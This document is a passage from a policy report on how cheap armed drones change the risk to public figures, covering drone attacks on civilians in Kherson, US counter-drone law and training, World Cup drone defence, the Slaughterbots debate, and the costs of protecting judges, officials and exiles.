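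The same interceptor would cost several times as much as a 500-dollar FPV drone. Jamming and nets make more sense against these drones because their cost does not rise with every drone. A regional official said nets in the Kherson region cost roughly 40,000 dollars a kilometre, so 207 kilometres would cost about 8.3 million dollars. At 500 dollars each, 5,600 drones a week cost 2.8 million dollars, so three weeks of attacks would cost about as much as all the nets. The nets also need repair, however, and nobody seems to have published what the region's jammers and gun crews cost.

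Defences that stop most drones can make killing someone cost far more than the price of one drone. At 500 dollars each, the 97,000 drones that Russia used in 2025 would have cost about 48 million dollars, and officials say they killed 130 people. That is more than 370,000 dollars for each death. The true figure for a civilian death must be lower, because Russia aimed many of those drones at soldiers and equipment.

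### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

Russian drone pilots began hunting civilians in Kherson in the summer of 2024, a practice that became known as the "human safari", according to Zabrisky's *How Kherson Became a Live Testing Ground for Drone Defence* (2026). For *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from the affected area and established where 124 videos of attacks were filmed. Pilots followed people who were walking, cycling, waiting at bus stops or travelling by car, and could see through the drone's camera that they were civilians. Units linked to the attacks, or people close to them, posted the videos online with warnings that anything moving in a "red zone" was a target.

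Most of the victims were men. Many were older people who could not move fast enough to escape. One man told the Commission he was in the courtyard of his building with a neighbour when he heard a drone and ran indoors. The explosive killed the neighbour, a 54-year-old who had not reached the door, and injured an older woman with low mobility who was sitting in the yard.

In October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported that the attacks spanned more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro and had killed over 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 since July 2024. It concluded that they amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. Few if any of these deaths were targeted killings, because the pilots attacked whoever they found. The attacks are evidence of how well a piloted drone can chase a person it has already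 found, but little evidence of how well it can find a particular person.

Russian authorities accuse Ukraine of similar attacks. The Commission could not reach a conclusion because Russia gave it no access and did not answer its questions. Kullab reports that in November 2026, occupation authorities in the neighbouring Zaporizhzhia region said a Ukrainian drone had struck a hospital vehicle, killing a nurse and a driver.

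Residents of Kherson changed their habits much as soldiers had. They stayed indoors when they could, went out on cloudy days and kept under trees. Buses and taxis stopped serving the most dangerous districts, so people had to walk, sometimes a long way, and were exposed for longer. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show that someone lived there. Shops and pharmacies closed. Drones also hit ambulances, and one wounded man walked about two hours to where an ambulance could collect him. Thousands of people left, and those who stayed were mostly old, unable to move easily, or caring for someone.

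Tokariuk (2025), in *A 'human safari'*, found residents still relying on trees, netting and staying indoors on clear days that December. Some of these precautions had already become less reliable. People told the Commission that drones now flew at night and in bad weather, and that pilots struck houses after seeing signs of movement around them. A strong enough building or a basement still helps. ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026) takes its title from an account of life in the city under Russian fire.

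No study has separated the effect of nets from that of jamming or of people staying at home. Official figures give a crude measure of their combined effect. In the thirty days to mid-August 2024, Prokudin counted about 3,300 drone attacks, seven deaths and 112 injuries, or one casualty for every 28 attacks. In 2025 officials counted 130 deaths and 1,195 injuries from 97,000 drones, or one casualty for every 73. Harm per drone seems to have fallen by more than half. The real fall may be smaller, because the earlier count may leave out drones that defenders stopped. Moving away also protected people from the drones, but it was a severe hardship.

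About 140,000 residents remained in October 2026, according to Mukhina. If a similar number lived there in 2025, the tens of thousands of drones used that year killed roughly one resident in 1,100. That is a yearly risk of about 0.09 per cent, a third of the risk of assassination that national leaders faced at the end of Jones and Olken's data. The danger was much higher near the river.

In October 2026 the region's civilian casualties from all weapons fell to six killed and 105 injured. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) suggests that a temporary local ceasefire partly explained the fall. While it lasted, the monitors documented no casualties from attacks in the region, only from mines. The toll rose again after the ceasefire ended, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over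 past day* (2026). Across Ukraine, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 that October, 19 per cent of all civilian casualties.

### What carries over to guarding one person

The interception rate in the Kherson region is a poor guide to how well guards would protect a minister from drones. In the first week of June 2026, a drone was launched at the region about every two minutes, and crews there are always on alert and get constant practice. A bodyguard may work for thirty years without seeing an armed drone, and then have a few seconds to recognise one. In the attacks on the homes of Mustafa al-Kadhimi and Benjamin Netanyahu, defenders shot down four of six drones in total, and one drone hit the house each time. Six drones are too few for a reliable rate, but those defenders had better equipment and more reason to be alert than most guards.

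An army can also tolerate failures that a bodyguard cannot. If it loses one truck in twenty, the other nineteen still deliver their supplies. A defence that stops 95 per cent of drones would still leave a public figure in serious danger during an attack. Most public figures are safe because attacks on them are rare, and counter-drone equipment does not directly change how often attacks happen.

Shelter is the wartime defence that transfers best to protecting public figures. They can choose to stay under cover, as Kherson's residents did out of fear, and usually with less hardship because they are in danger mainly at a few places and times. A judge can enter a courthouse through an underground garage without being exposed. Netting a mayor's whole five-kilometre route to work would make little sense, since it would cost 200,000 dollars at Kherson's rate and show everyone the route. Netting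 the fifty metres between a courthouse door and the car park would cost about 2,000 dollars. Varying times and routes also helps, more than it could in Kherson, where pilots attacked anyone who happened to be outside. Staying under cover, like secrecy, makes public work harder, and budgets for guards and nets don't account for that.

In a peaceful city, an ambulance can usually reach a wounded official within minutes, whereas in Kherson fear of further strikes delayed help for many people, and some of them died. The attacker is also usually within reach of the police. The pilots who attack Kherson sit across the Dnipro, which Ukrainian officers cannot cross, so the defenders can only deal with drones already in the air. In a peaceful city, the police may be able to arrest the pilot before the launch, as they did in the Belgian and White House plots, or soon afterwards.

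Jamming and gunfire are the battlefield defenses least suited to protecting public figures. Soldiers in Kherson can fire at anything overhead and jam any frequency they choose. Guards in a crowded square must consider where their bullets will land and which phones or radios jamming will cut off, and in most countries the law allows very few of them to jam or shoot at a drone.

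## Drone defence in cities at peace

Most public figures live in cities where, until recently, almost nobody had the legal right to stop a drone. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a police officer who shot one down risked breaking the federal ban on destroying aircraft. Jamming one broke communications law, and taking over its controls could count as hacking. Even tracking a drone by intercepting its radio signals could fall under the wiretapping laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

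### Who may stop a drone

Congress made exceptions for federal agencies first. In 2018 it gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to track, seize or destroy drones that threatened certain facilities and events. The agencies could not keep up with demand. Since 2018, stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and DHS for help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, about one request in 1,600, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental*.

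The Safer Skies Act of December 2025 extended these powers to state, local and tribal police and to prison agencies. It also let the federal departments act wherever they need to protect the public, not only at listed sites. The local powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them.

Detailed rules followed on 1 July 2026, in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*. An officer can qualify to detect drones and warn their pilots by taking an online course, but must train for two weeks at an FBI school in Alabama to qualify to stop one. Before acting, the officer must judge that the particular drone poses a "credible threat", then choose the least disruptive method that works. If there is time, the officer should warn the pilot first. An officer may not bring a drone down if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does.

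The rules let police protect people as well as buildings, so a police department could in principle guard a mayor's house against drones. Contractors cannot qualify, so the private guards whom some threatened judges have hired may watch for drones with cameras or microphones but still may not bring one down.

A day after the rules appeared, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that trained local officers acting under the new law may jam drones, according to its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the ruling conflicts with the commission's earlier reading of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

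A shortage of trained officers now limits local drone defence more than the law does. By 1 July the FBI school had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) puts the number of US police and prison agencies at more than 18,500. FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand* reported that the FBI expected to train another 250 officers by the end of the next fiscal year. At 250 a year, training one officer for each agency would take 74 years.

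That figure exaggerates the problem, because trained officers may help neighbouring forces and most small towns will never need a specialist. But a city that does need specialists needs more than one. Some departments had trained only one person and could cover six hours a day when they needed 16, Charles Werner of the public-safety group DroneResponders told FedScoop. Rohlfing, a US Navy officer, proposes that states run their own courses to federal standards. In October, 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

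The military has a supporting role. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (Olay 2025, *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force*). The task force tests and buys counter-drone equipment and coordinates the armed forces with the FBI and other agencies. By April 2026 it had committed more than $600 million to military operations, the World Cup and homeland defence (Scher 2026, *Joint Task Force commits more than $600 million*). MeriTalk reports that it should run for 36 months. After the first year its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said there was still "a ton of work to do" (Vincent 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

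Other democracies have made similar changes at different speeds. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, describes Britain as perhaps the most active. After drones shut Gatwick Airport in December 2018, a 2021 Act gave British police more powers against drones and their pilots, and the government restricted flights around sensitive sites. Germany was still changing its law in March 2026. Its government was drafting counter-drone powers for the police and wanted to let soldiers stop drones over critical infrastructure, a sensitive proposal because the constitution limits what the army may do at home. In Australia the communications regulator bans even possessing a jammer, with narrow exemptions, so police can use one only in exceptional circumstances.

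### Why police seldom shoot or jam over a crowd

Over a full stadium, stray bullets, an interceptor or the drone itself could fall on spectators. Jamming can cut off phone and radio signals, and a jammed drone still has to come down somewhere. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that jamming can also disturb the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing aircraft. According to CSIS, officials who ran the World Cup's air defence expected to have about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do.

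Events in Texas in February 2026 showed that this caution has a basis. The border agency had begun using a military laser against drones before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finished its safety review, so the FAA announced a ten-day halt to all flights at El Paso airport. The White House intervened, and the FAA lifted the order after about eight hours. Days later the military used the laser to shoot down one of the border agency's own drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*). The FAA and the Pentagon agreed terms for the laser's use in April. By November the FAA had approved more than 1,000 counter-drone deployments, and some reviews now take 24 hours.

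The mistake in Texas also illustrates the general difficulty of telling apart the police, television and delivery drones that fly over a city. DHS warned before the World Cup that different agencies' systems could also interfere with each other if they were not coordinated.

Police therefore prefer methods that keep the drone in one piece. The World Cup's organisers publicly chose one system that catches a drone in a net and tows it away, and another that takes over the drone's controls and lands it. TWZ suggests that interceptor drones without explosives may also be suitable, since they do less damage on the ground. All this makes defence more expensive in a city than on a battlefield, where soldiers can jam drones freely.

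### The World Cup and the White House event

The 2026 World Cup was the largest peacetime test of drone defence so far. The United States hosted 78 matches in 11 cities over 39 days. The FAA banned drones within three nautical miles of each stadium on match days and in smaller zones around fan festivals, hotels and training grounds. Pilots who broke the ban faced fines of up to 100,000 dollars, and teams of federal and local officers waited on the ground to find them.

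The running totals below come from ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*, Field Level Media, DroneDJ (2026) and FedScoop.

| Point in the tournament | Unauthorised drones detected | Drones seized |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | over 600 | |
| Late June | | over 300 |
| Early July | 1,139 | over 500 |
| After the final on 19 July | nearly 1,700 | about 700 |

Detections fell from about 60 a day in the first ten days to fewer than 40 a day afterwards. Fines and publicity may have discouraged some pilots, but there were also fewer matches as teams were eliminated. In the tournament's first week, Werner told McNabb that unauthorised drones had appeared at every match up to then, despite a large publicity campaign (McNabb, *From “Predictable Surprise” to Policy Priority*, 2026).

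The FBI also counted more than 400 times that officers acted to stop a drone. Even if none of these drones were among those seized, close to 600 of the drones detected, about a third, fall into neither group. Some of their pilots probably landed them after a warning or flew them away. Officials have not disclosed how officers stopped the others, though they told DroneDJ in early July that they had dealt with more than 300 without using force.

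The final federal tally, in the White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026), records no major incidents. But there is no public evidence that anyone tried to attack a match with a drone. Field Level Media reported in June that nothing suggested the seized drones were armed or part of a planned attack. Ana Healander, whose company supplied the software that Kansas City used to coordinate its defences, told The Drone Girl (*700+ drones seized at World Cup*, 2026) that most unauthorised pilots there had failed to check the flight restrictions. High-risk flying was "a small slice of the total".

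The tournament is therefore good evidence that police can find many careless pilots, but weak evidence of how they would cope with an attacker. CSIS makes the same point, noting that the new chain of command had faced only hobbyists. The published record also lacks a full breakdown of arrests and charges, and nobody can count the drones that the sensors missed.

The US government gave the host states and the capital region $250 million for counter-drone work, or about $3.2 million per match and $360,000 per drone seized. The cost per drone is a somewhat unfair measure, because the cities keep the equipment and the defences may have deterred some pilots. Kansas City now uses its system to manage everyday drone traffic, including parcel deliveries. But the grant does not cover upkeep after September 2028, and CSIS doubts that every state will keep its trained operators.

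The White House cage fights on 14 June had the same federal security rating as the Super Bowl. Drones are illegal over Washington, so the Secret Service asked guests to leave theirs at home. Police planned to fly their own drones, but the service still wanted the public to report any they saw. The service has not disclosed its counter-drone measures, which went untested because of the arrests in the alleged plot.

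Finding the pilot is harder away from such events. Paterson and Khalil write that American military sites reported about 350 drone intrusions in 2024, and that weeks of investigation did not identify the operators. The police can search the streets around a stadium for a few hours, but they cannot do that every day around every base, courthouse and mayor's home.

### Controls built into drones

Governments have also tried to control the drones themselves. Remote identification works roughly like a number plate. The drone broadcasts an identity code, its position and usually the position of its pilot or take-off point, so that nearby police can see whose it is. No-fly software, or geofencing, checks the drone's position against a map of restricted areas and either warns the pilot or stops the drone from flying there. The European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan all require makers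 to build in safety features of this general kind.

The Chinese company DJI makes around 70 per cent of the world's consumer drones, so its choices can matter more than any one country's law. In November 2025 it announced that it would stop blocking flights in restricted areas worldwide, and its drones now only warn pilots about them. Paterson and Khalil take this as proof that such restrictions depend on the maker's cooperation.

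It is unclear how much protection was lost when DJI's hard limits ended. American football stadiums logged about a dozen drone incursions in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023, while the limits were still in force. Better detection must explain part of that rise, and there might have been more incursions without the limits, but the limits didn't keep drones away from stadiums.

In December 2025 the FCC put DJI on its list of equipment that threatens national security, which bars the company's new models from sale in the United States. In July 2026 the commission was considering wider restrictions that would also cover components, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These measures respond to fears about China and dependence on foreign suppliers. They do not restrict the drones that Americans already own, and they have no effect in other countries. They may even hinder the police,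 since many American forces fly DJI drones.

These controls are cheap and useful against careless pilots. An on-screen warning tells hobbyists about flight restrictions they didn't know existed, and an identity code lets the police find and fine the pilot. A warning or a fine will not deter someone planning a murder, who already accepts the risk of a life sentence. Paterson and Khalil say that determined users can disable such features, and people who build drones at home don't have to install them.

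The controls may still help indirectly against attackers by reducing the number of harmless drones. Suppose, as an invented example, that sensors at a series of events detect 1,700 drones flown by careless pilots and one hostile drone. An officer who knew nothing else about a drone would be right to think it almost certainly harmless. If warnings kept away nine in ten of the careless pilots, 170 harmless drones would remain alongside the hostile one, and officers would have about a tenth as many to check. Identity codes would let them rule out many of the rest.

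### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, a company unveils a palm-sized drone that finds a person by face recognition and kills them. Attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists, and the authorities can neither stop the attacks nor identify the attackers. Russell worried that if no human has to guide each weapon, a small group can launch as many as it can afford.

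Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied within weeks that the film was "very much science fiction" (CNAS, 2017).

He argued that the film rests on four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

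Russell and three co-authors replied to Scharre in January 2018. They maintained that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction" and argued that an arms race would shift power from states restrained by treaties and trade to unrestrained groups, according to passages in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They also rejected Scharre's doubts about a ban (see "Threats of killing as a means of control" for the prospects for a treaty). In his final response, in CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond.

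Scharre has turned out to be partly wrong about mass production. Governments now buy small armed drones by the million, which few people expected in 2017, but they bought them to fight other armies, and people still steer most of them. The closest parallel to the film's drone attacks on civilians is the Russian campaign in Kherson, where human pilots chose the victims.

Scharre's confidence in state control looks weaker still, because armed groups did not need to steal drones from an arsenal. Bryan Stevens, an FBI official, told the task force's summit in August 2026 that drones in Middle Eastern wars and in New Jersey police cases sometimes use "the same airframes you can buy online". Scharre partly conceded this in 2017, when he wrote that terrorists already had access to the basic technology. Terrorists do not yet have a small drone that recognises a chosen person, either because governments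 have kept it from them or because nobody has made one work.

Armed groups that control territory have used drones in large coordinated attacks. Paterson and Khalil report that Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and they credit drones with an important part in the rebel advance that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. Both groups could train and build in relative safety on the territory they held. In countries at peace, the known plots have involved a few people and a few drones, and most have failed. Russell and his co-authors were right that armed groups would gain power from drones, but states at war have gained at least as much.

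The film's claim that no defence exists was wrong. Ukraine stops most of the drones that Russia sends, and police at the World Cup found hundreds of drone pilots. But Scharre's argument depends on defences being in place where attackers might strike, and peaceful countries have been slow to install them. Congress took seven years after first giving counter-drone powers to civilian agencies to extend them to local police, and half a year later only 61 local officers had finished the training course. Those officers and their equipment went mainly to stadiums. In most cities, a judge driving home on an ordinary weekday has no drone defence, and relies on very few people wanting to kill judges and most of those who do still using guns.

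## Who gets protection and what more of it would cost

How much a cheap drone adds to a person's danger depends on what protection that person already has. Protection has several layers, and few people get all of them. One is threat assessment, which means working out who might attack and whether they could. The U.S. Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, tries to establish a suspect's "true intent, motive, and ability to harm" even when no prosecution is likely, according to its *FY 2027 Performance Budget* (2026). The other layers are guards, secure buildings, secrecy about the person's movements, and the emergency response, which affects whether the wounded survive and whether the attacker escapes.

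The same layers apply to a single event. *Enhancing Security for High-Profile Figures at Public Gatherings* (2026), from the US Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team, advises organisers to keep unnecessary details private, screen bags and temporary staff, and agree beforehand who can stop the event. It adds that most public gatherings in the United States get no federal help with security.

Threat assessment costs more as the number of suspicious people and messages rises, whoever the target is, while guards cost more with every extra protectee and every extra hour. A secure building protects everyone inside it. The American courts have $892 million for security in fiscal 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Court Security*, and the money protects jurors, staff and visitors as well as judges. So governments tend to offer threat assessment and secure buildings to many people but full-time guards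 to very few.

### Four groups of public figures

Heads of government get every layer of protection. Federal News Network's *Secret Service budget request amps up hiring goals* (2026) reports that the US Secret Service asked for $3.5 billion for fiscal 2027 and 852 more positions, 520 of them for special agents. Some of that money pays for investigating financial crime, so the total isn't the cost of guarding the president. But the requested positions outnumber the 489 that the Marshals Service has for all its protective operations.

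With those 489 positions, the marshals protect about 2,700 judges and are responsible for about 30,300 prosecutors and court officials, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Facts and Figures 2026* (2025). Their budget for protective operations is $186 million in fiscal 2026, or about $5,600 for each of those people. In fiscal 2025 the service gave 18 people full security details and guarded the homes of the Supreme Court justices, its director told the Senate (Serralta, *Statement of Gadyaces S. Serralta*, 2026). Most judges instead have a well-protected courthouse and perhaps an alarm at home. In April 2025, 1,972 of 2,726 eligible judges were enrolled in the marshals' home security programme, according to Fix the Court's *Document Dump* (2026).

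The Capitol Police guard the buildings where members of Congress work, and local police help protect most members at home. The number of local departments with a formal agreement to do this, under which the Capitol Police can reimburse them, rose from about 115 to more than 350 in 2025, according to the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026). After the murder of Melissa Hortman that June, the House of Representatives raised each member's allowance for personal security from $150 to $5,000 a month, and raised it again in the autumn. The courts pay about $57 an hour for a contract guard, so $5,000 a month would buy a little under three hours of guarding a day.

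Local officials have much less protection. The United States has around half a million elected officials, most of them in local government, and they depend on police forces that may have only a few officers on duty. The U.S. Marshals do not protect state judges either. In October 2023 a man shot and killed Andrew Wilkinson, a Maryland judge, outside Wilkinson's home, hours after Wilkinson ruled against him in a divorce case. Dissidents living abroad usually have the least protection, because they hold no office in the country where they live.

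| Group | Usual protection | Likely main effect of cheap armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Full-time guards, secret movements, secure buildings, drone defence | More spending on drone defence, which a rich state can afford |
| Legislators and judges | Secure workplaces; guards elsewhere mostly after a serious threat | Less risk of death or capture for the attacker |
| Local officials | Local police, usually after a threat | The same, with fewer police to investigate |
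| Dissidents abroad | Warnings and advice, sometimes a move to another address | Another option for states that already hire killers |

The balance may shift furthest toward attackers when the target has a few guards but no drone defence, such as a threatened mayor or a minister in a poor country. Guards make an attack in person dangerous for the attacker, and a remote weapon removes much of that danger. A gunman could already reach someone with no guards, so a drone mostly helps the attacker get away. That could still lead to more attacks on unguarded people if fear of capture now deters attackers.

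### Counts of threats

The Capitol Police handled 14,938 threat cases in 2025, up 58 per cent from 9,474 in 2024. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) gives separate figures for federal judges.

| Year | Capitol Police cases | Threats to federal judges | Judges threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,501 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 8,008 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 9,474 | 509 | 379 |
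| 2025 | 14,938 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | | 347 | 266 |

The marshals count by fiscal year, which starts in October, and the Capitol Police count by calendar year. The Capitol Police figure covers concerning statements and behaviour directed at members of Congress, their families, their staff and the buildings. Part of the increase may come from better reporting. The force opened a round-the-clock reporting centre in 2024, and one of its chiefs said outreach to congressional offices was bringing in more reports.

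Threats against judges peaked in 2023. By mid-June 2026, investigators had identified 266 of about 2,600 active judges as targets, roughly one in ten. At that pace, the fiscal year would end with about 490 threats, fewer than in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats* (2026) reports that court officials told Congress in March that "security incidents of significant concern" had risen by 57 per cent in fiscal 2025 and were "on pace to rise again". Yet the marshals' total number of investigations fell slightly that year, from 822 to 807. The trend depends on what officials count, and it may also differ between courts. Justice Elena Kagan told the Senate in July 2026 that the Supreme Court's police expected threats against the justices to rise by 38 per cent this year (Inkstick's *What’s Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges*).

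All these figures are for threats, and attacks are far rarer. Since 1979, three serving federal judges have been murdered because of their work, and gunmen looking for two others killed members of their families, including Judge Salas's son. The Secret Service's study also found that threats are a poor guide to who will attack. The counts are better evidence of how much hostility officials face and how much work the police have.

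### One guard post for every judge

A week has 168 hours and a full-time officer works about 40 of them, so one post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 officers. A post for each of 2,600 judges would need about 11,000 officers, before allowing for leave, sickness or training. If those reduce each officer's working year to 1,800 hours, the number rises to about 12,700.

The Marshals Service has 3,892 authorised deputies, who also hunt fugitives, move prisoners and protect witnesses. It budgets $425,300 a year for each fully trained deputy, including equipment and training. The courts pay about $118,000 a year for each contract guard position. The table applies these two prices to all 2,600 judges.

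| Protection for every judge | Staff needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One post, contract guards | about 11,000 | $1.3 billion |
| One post, deputy marshals | about 11,000 | $4.6 billion |
| A full detail of 20 deputies | 52,000 | $22 billion |
| The whole Marshals Service today | 3,892 deputies | $1.7 billion |

Keeping one deputy at each judge's side would take nearly three times the deputies and budget the service has now. Extending the same protection to half a million elected officials would take about 2.1 million officers, nearly three times the number of police officers in the United States.

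Guards stop some attacks. In June 2022 a man travelled from California with a gun to kill Justice Brett Kavanaugh, saw deputy marshals outside the house, walked away and called the emergency services on himself. But at a rate of five attacks in 47 years, a post for every judge would prevent only about one attack every nine years, even if it stopped them all. At $4.6 billion a year, that is more than $40 billion per prevented attack. If drones made attacks ten times as common, the cost would still be more than $4 billion each. These figures leave out the value to judges of feeling safe, but that value would have to be very large to justify the cost.

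Temporary protection costs much less. Suppose the marshals gave each of the 396 judges threatened in fiscal 2025 one round-the-clock post for 30 days. That would take about 137 deputies working all year and cost about $58 million, less than a third of the current budget for protective operations. The service already works roughly this way, usually setting up a detail in response to a particular threat and keeping it for a limited time. But this approach relies on a warning, and some attackers give none that reaches the police.

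Even this limited approach is becoming harder to staff. The marshals now run between five and nine full-time details a year, up from one or two, not counting details that other agencies pay for or the protection of the justices' homes. The service repeatedly takes people off other work to staff them. For fiscal 2027 it asked for 78 more positions for protective operations and 533 for immigration enforcement.

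Selective protection also gives power to whoever decides who gets it. The Biden administration kept guards for some officials whom Iran had threatened over the killing of Qassem Soleimani, and Trump withdrew protection from some former advisers soon after returning to office, according to Frank's *Third Trump Cabinet member moves to military base amid Iran threats* (2026). Judges have a related worry, because the marshals who protect them answer to the attorney general, whose department is a party to many of their cases. In *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions*, the ethics watchdog CREW proposes a security office inside the judiciary that could pay states or private companies for emergency protection, while the marshals would keep the main responsibility.

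### Keeping home addresses private

All five of those attacks on federal judges and their families happened at the judge's home. Courthouses have guards and screening all day, but a judge's home address may be easy to find online. Making the address harder to find costs much less than guarding the house, and it works against both gunmen and drones.

The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, passed in December 2022 and named after Judge Salas's son, lets federal judges have their home addresses and other personal details removed from federal agencies' websites and from the files that data brokers sell. The courts run a programme that finds such details and requests their removal. About 80 per cent of sitting judges, more than 100 retired judges and 1,200 relatives have enrolled, according to U.S. Courts. The wider programme that includes this work cost $10.5 million in fiscal 2023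 and has $19.3 million for fiscal 2026. If all the 2026 money went on the roughly 3,400 people enrolled, it would come to about $5,700 each. A round-the-clock post of deputies costs about $1.8 million per judge, more than 300 times as much.

State and local governments also hold addresses, for example in property records, and the federal act leaves a large gap by offering them grants to remove the addresses rather than requiring it. Congress provided the first $7.5 million in fiscal 2026, which would cover only a small number of applicants, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Capitol Hill Day 2026 Resource Materials* (2026). The association, which represents lawyers who practise in federal courts, wants another $10 million.

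Some states have their own laws. Judges in Wisconsin can ask agencies to withhold the addresses of their main home and up to two others, and can opt out of public searches of land records. They must first send a notarised request to each agency concerned, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Legislative and administrative updates to judicial privacy protections now in effect*. New Jersey's Daniel's Law goes further by letting judges, police officers and some other officials sue companies that ignore a request. The privacy group EPIC (2025) reports that data brokers have refused to comply, arguing that the law violates their freedom of speech. In August 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that a company can be liable whatever its state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). A federal appeals court was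 still considering whether the law is constitutional.

Such laws can also hide information the public has reason to know. Charlie Kratovil, a New Jersey journalist, wanted to publish the address of New Brunswick's police director to prove that the director lived about two hours' drive from the city. The state's Supreme Court ruled against Kratovil in 2025 but left him free to name the town. A voter checking whether a candidate lives in the district could face the same problem.

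There is little evidence on whether these laws prevent attacks. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the courts set measurable goals for their removal programme. The courts adopted an evaluation method, and the auditors closed the recommendation in March 2025, but the courts' budget papers contain no results. Attacks are also too rare to show whether the laws work. At the rate since 1979, there would be about a 65 per cent chance of no attack in the four years after the act passed, even if it had no effect.

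Lesser forms of harassment happen often enough to study. In fiscal 2025 the marshals investigated more than 100 cases of people sending unordered pizzas to the homes of judges or their relatives. More than 20 of the orders were in Daniel Anderl's name. The senders wanted the judges to know that they had the address. This happened more than two years after the law passed, so address removal had not worked for everyone, although some senders may have used old lists. A better test would be to hire people to search for the addresses of consenting judges, some enrolled and some not, and compare how often and how quickly they find them.

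### Dissidents abroad

A government that wants to kill an exile can often find the person through relatives, informers or hired investigators, so laws that hide home addresses help less. In August 2019 a gunman killed Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Georgian who had fought Russian forces in Chechnya, in a Berlin park. A German court later found that the Russian state had ordered the killing. In June 2023 gunmen killed Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Canadian who campaigned for a separate Sikh state, outside his temple in British Columbia. Canada suspects agents of the Indian government, and India denies any involvement.

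Many plots fail. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2024 that it and the police had dealt with 20 Iranian-backed plots since January 2022 that could have killed people in Britain. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team describes an Iranian agent who used criminals he had met in an American prison to follow an American critic of the regime and plan the critic's murder. After the FBI shared details with a university where the critic was due to speak, the event was cancelled.

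Host states mainly give exiles information. British and Canadian police warn people when they learn of a credible threat to their lives, and American intelligence agencies have a similar duty. The police may also advise on home security, patrol more often or help the person to move. Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist in New York whom Iranian agents have tried to kidnap and to kill, says that she has moved about 20 times. Permanent guards are unusual, partly for the same reason as with judges. A country may have thousands of exiles with reason to fear their government, and police seldom know which of them will be attacked next. A warning alone may not be enough, as Canadian authorities had reportedly warned Nijjar before he was killed.

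Governments can also try to deter the sponsors of attacks. Germany expelled Russian diplomats over Khangoshvili's killing in Berlin, and Canada expelled Indian diplomats in October 2024. This costs much less than guarding every exile, but the government has to identify the sponsor, and other interests can lead it to weaken the deterrent. In 2024 Germany released Khangoshvili's killer, whom a court had sentenced to life in prison, in a prisoner exchange with Russia.

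In these cases, the killers and plotters relied on guns and hired criminals. A drone would help a lone attacker with a grievance more than it would help a government that can hire killers. The danger could grow more if drones let poorer governments, or officials acting on their own, attempt killings they cannot arrange now.

### Life behind guards

Around six senior Trump administration officials now live in military housing in Washington, a historically high number, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump officials to move into Washington military housing amid Iranian threats*, which cites CNN. Not all of them moved in response to assassination plots. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited Iranian threats. Kristi Noem moved while she was homeland security secretary, after the location of her apartment building became public, Frank reports. Stephen Miller, a senior White House official,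 moved with his family after a protester handed out flyers with their address. A White House official described a campaign of stalking and threats against the Millers, whereas CNN described a one-woman protest.

The officials must pay their own rent, but the moves have other drawbacks. They take up houses meant for senior officers, and Democrats in Congress want the Pentagon to justify the arrangement by spring 2027. Thomas Kahn, who studies Congress and the presidency at American University, told CNN that such officials were "already living in a bubble" because of their security details. Living behind a controlled gate also keeps peaceful protesters away from an official's home, though families may reasonably want protesters to go to the office instead.

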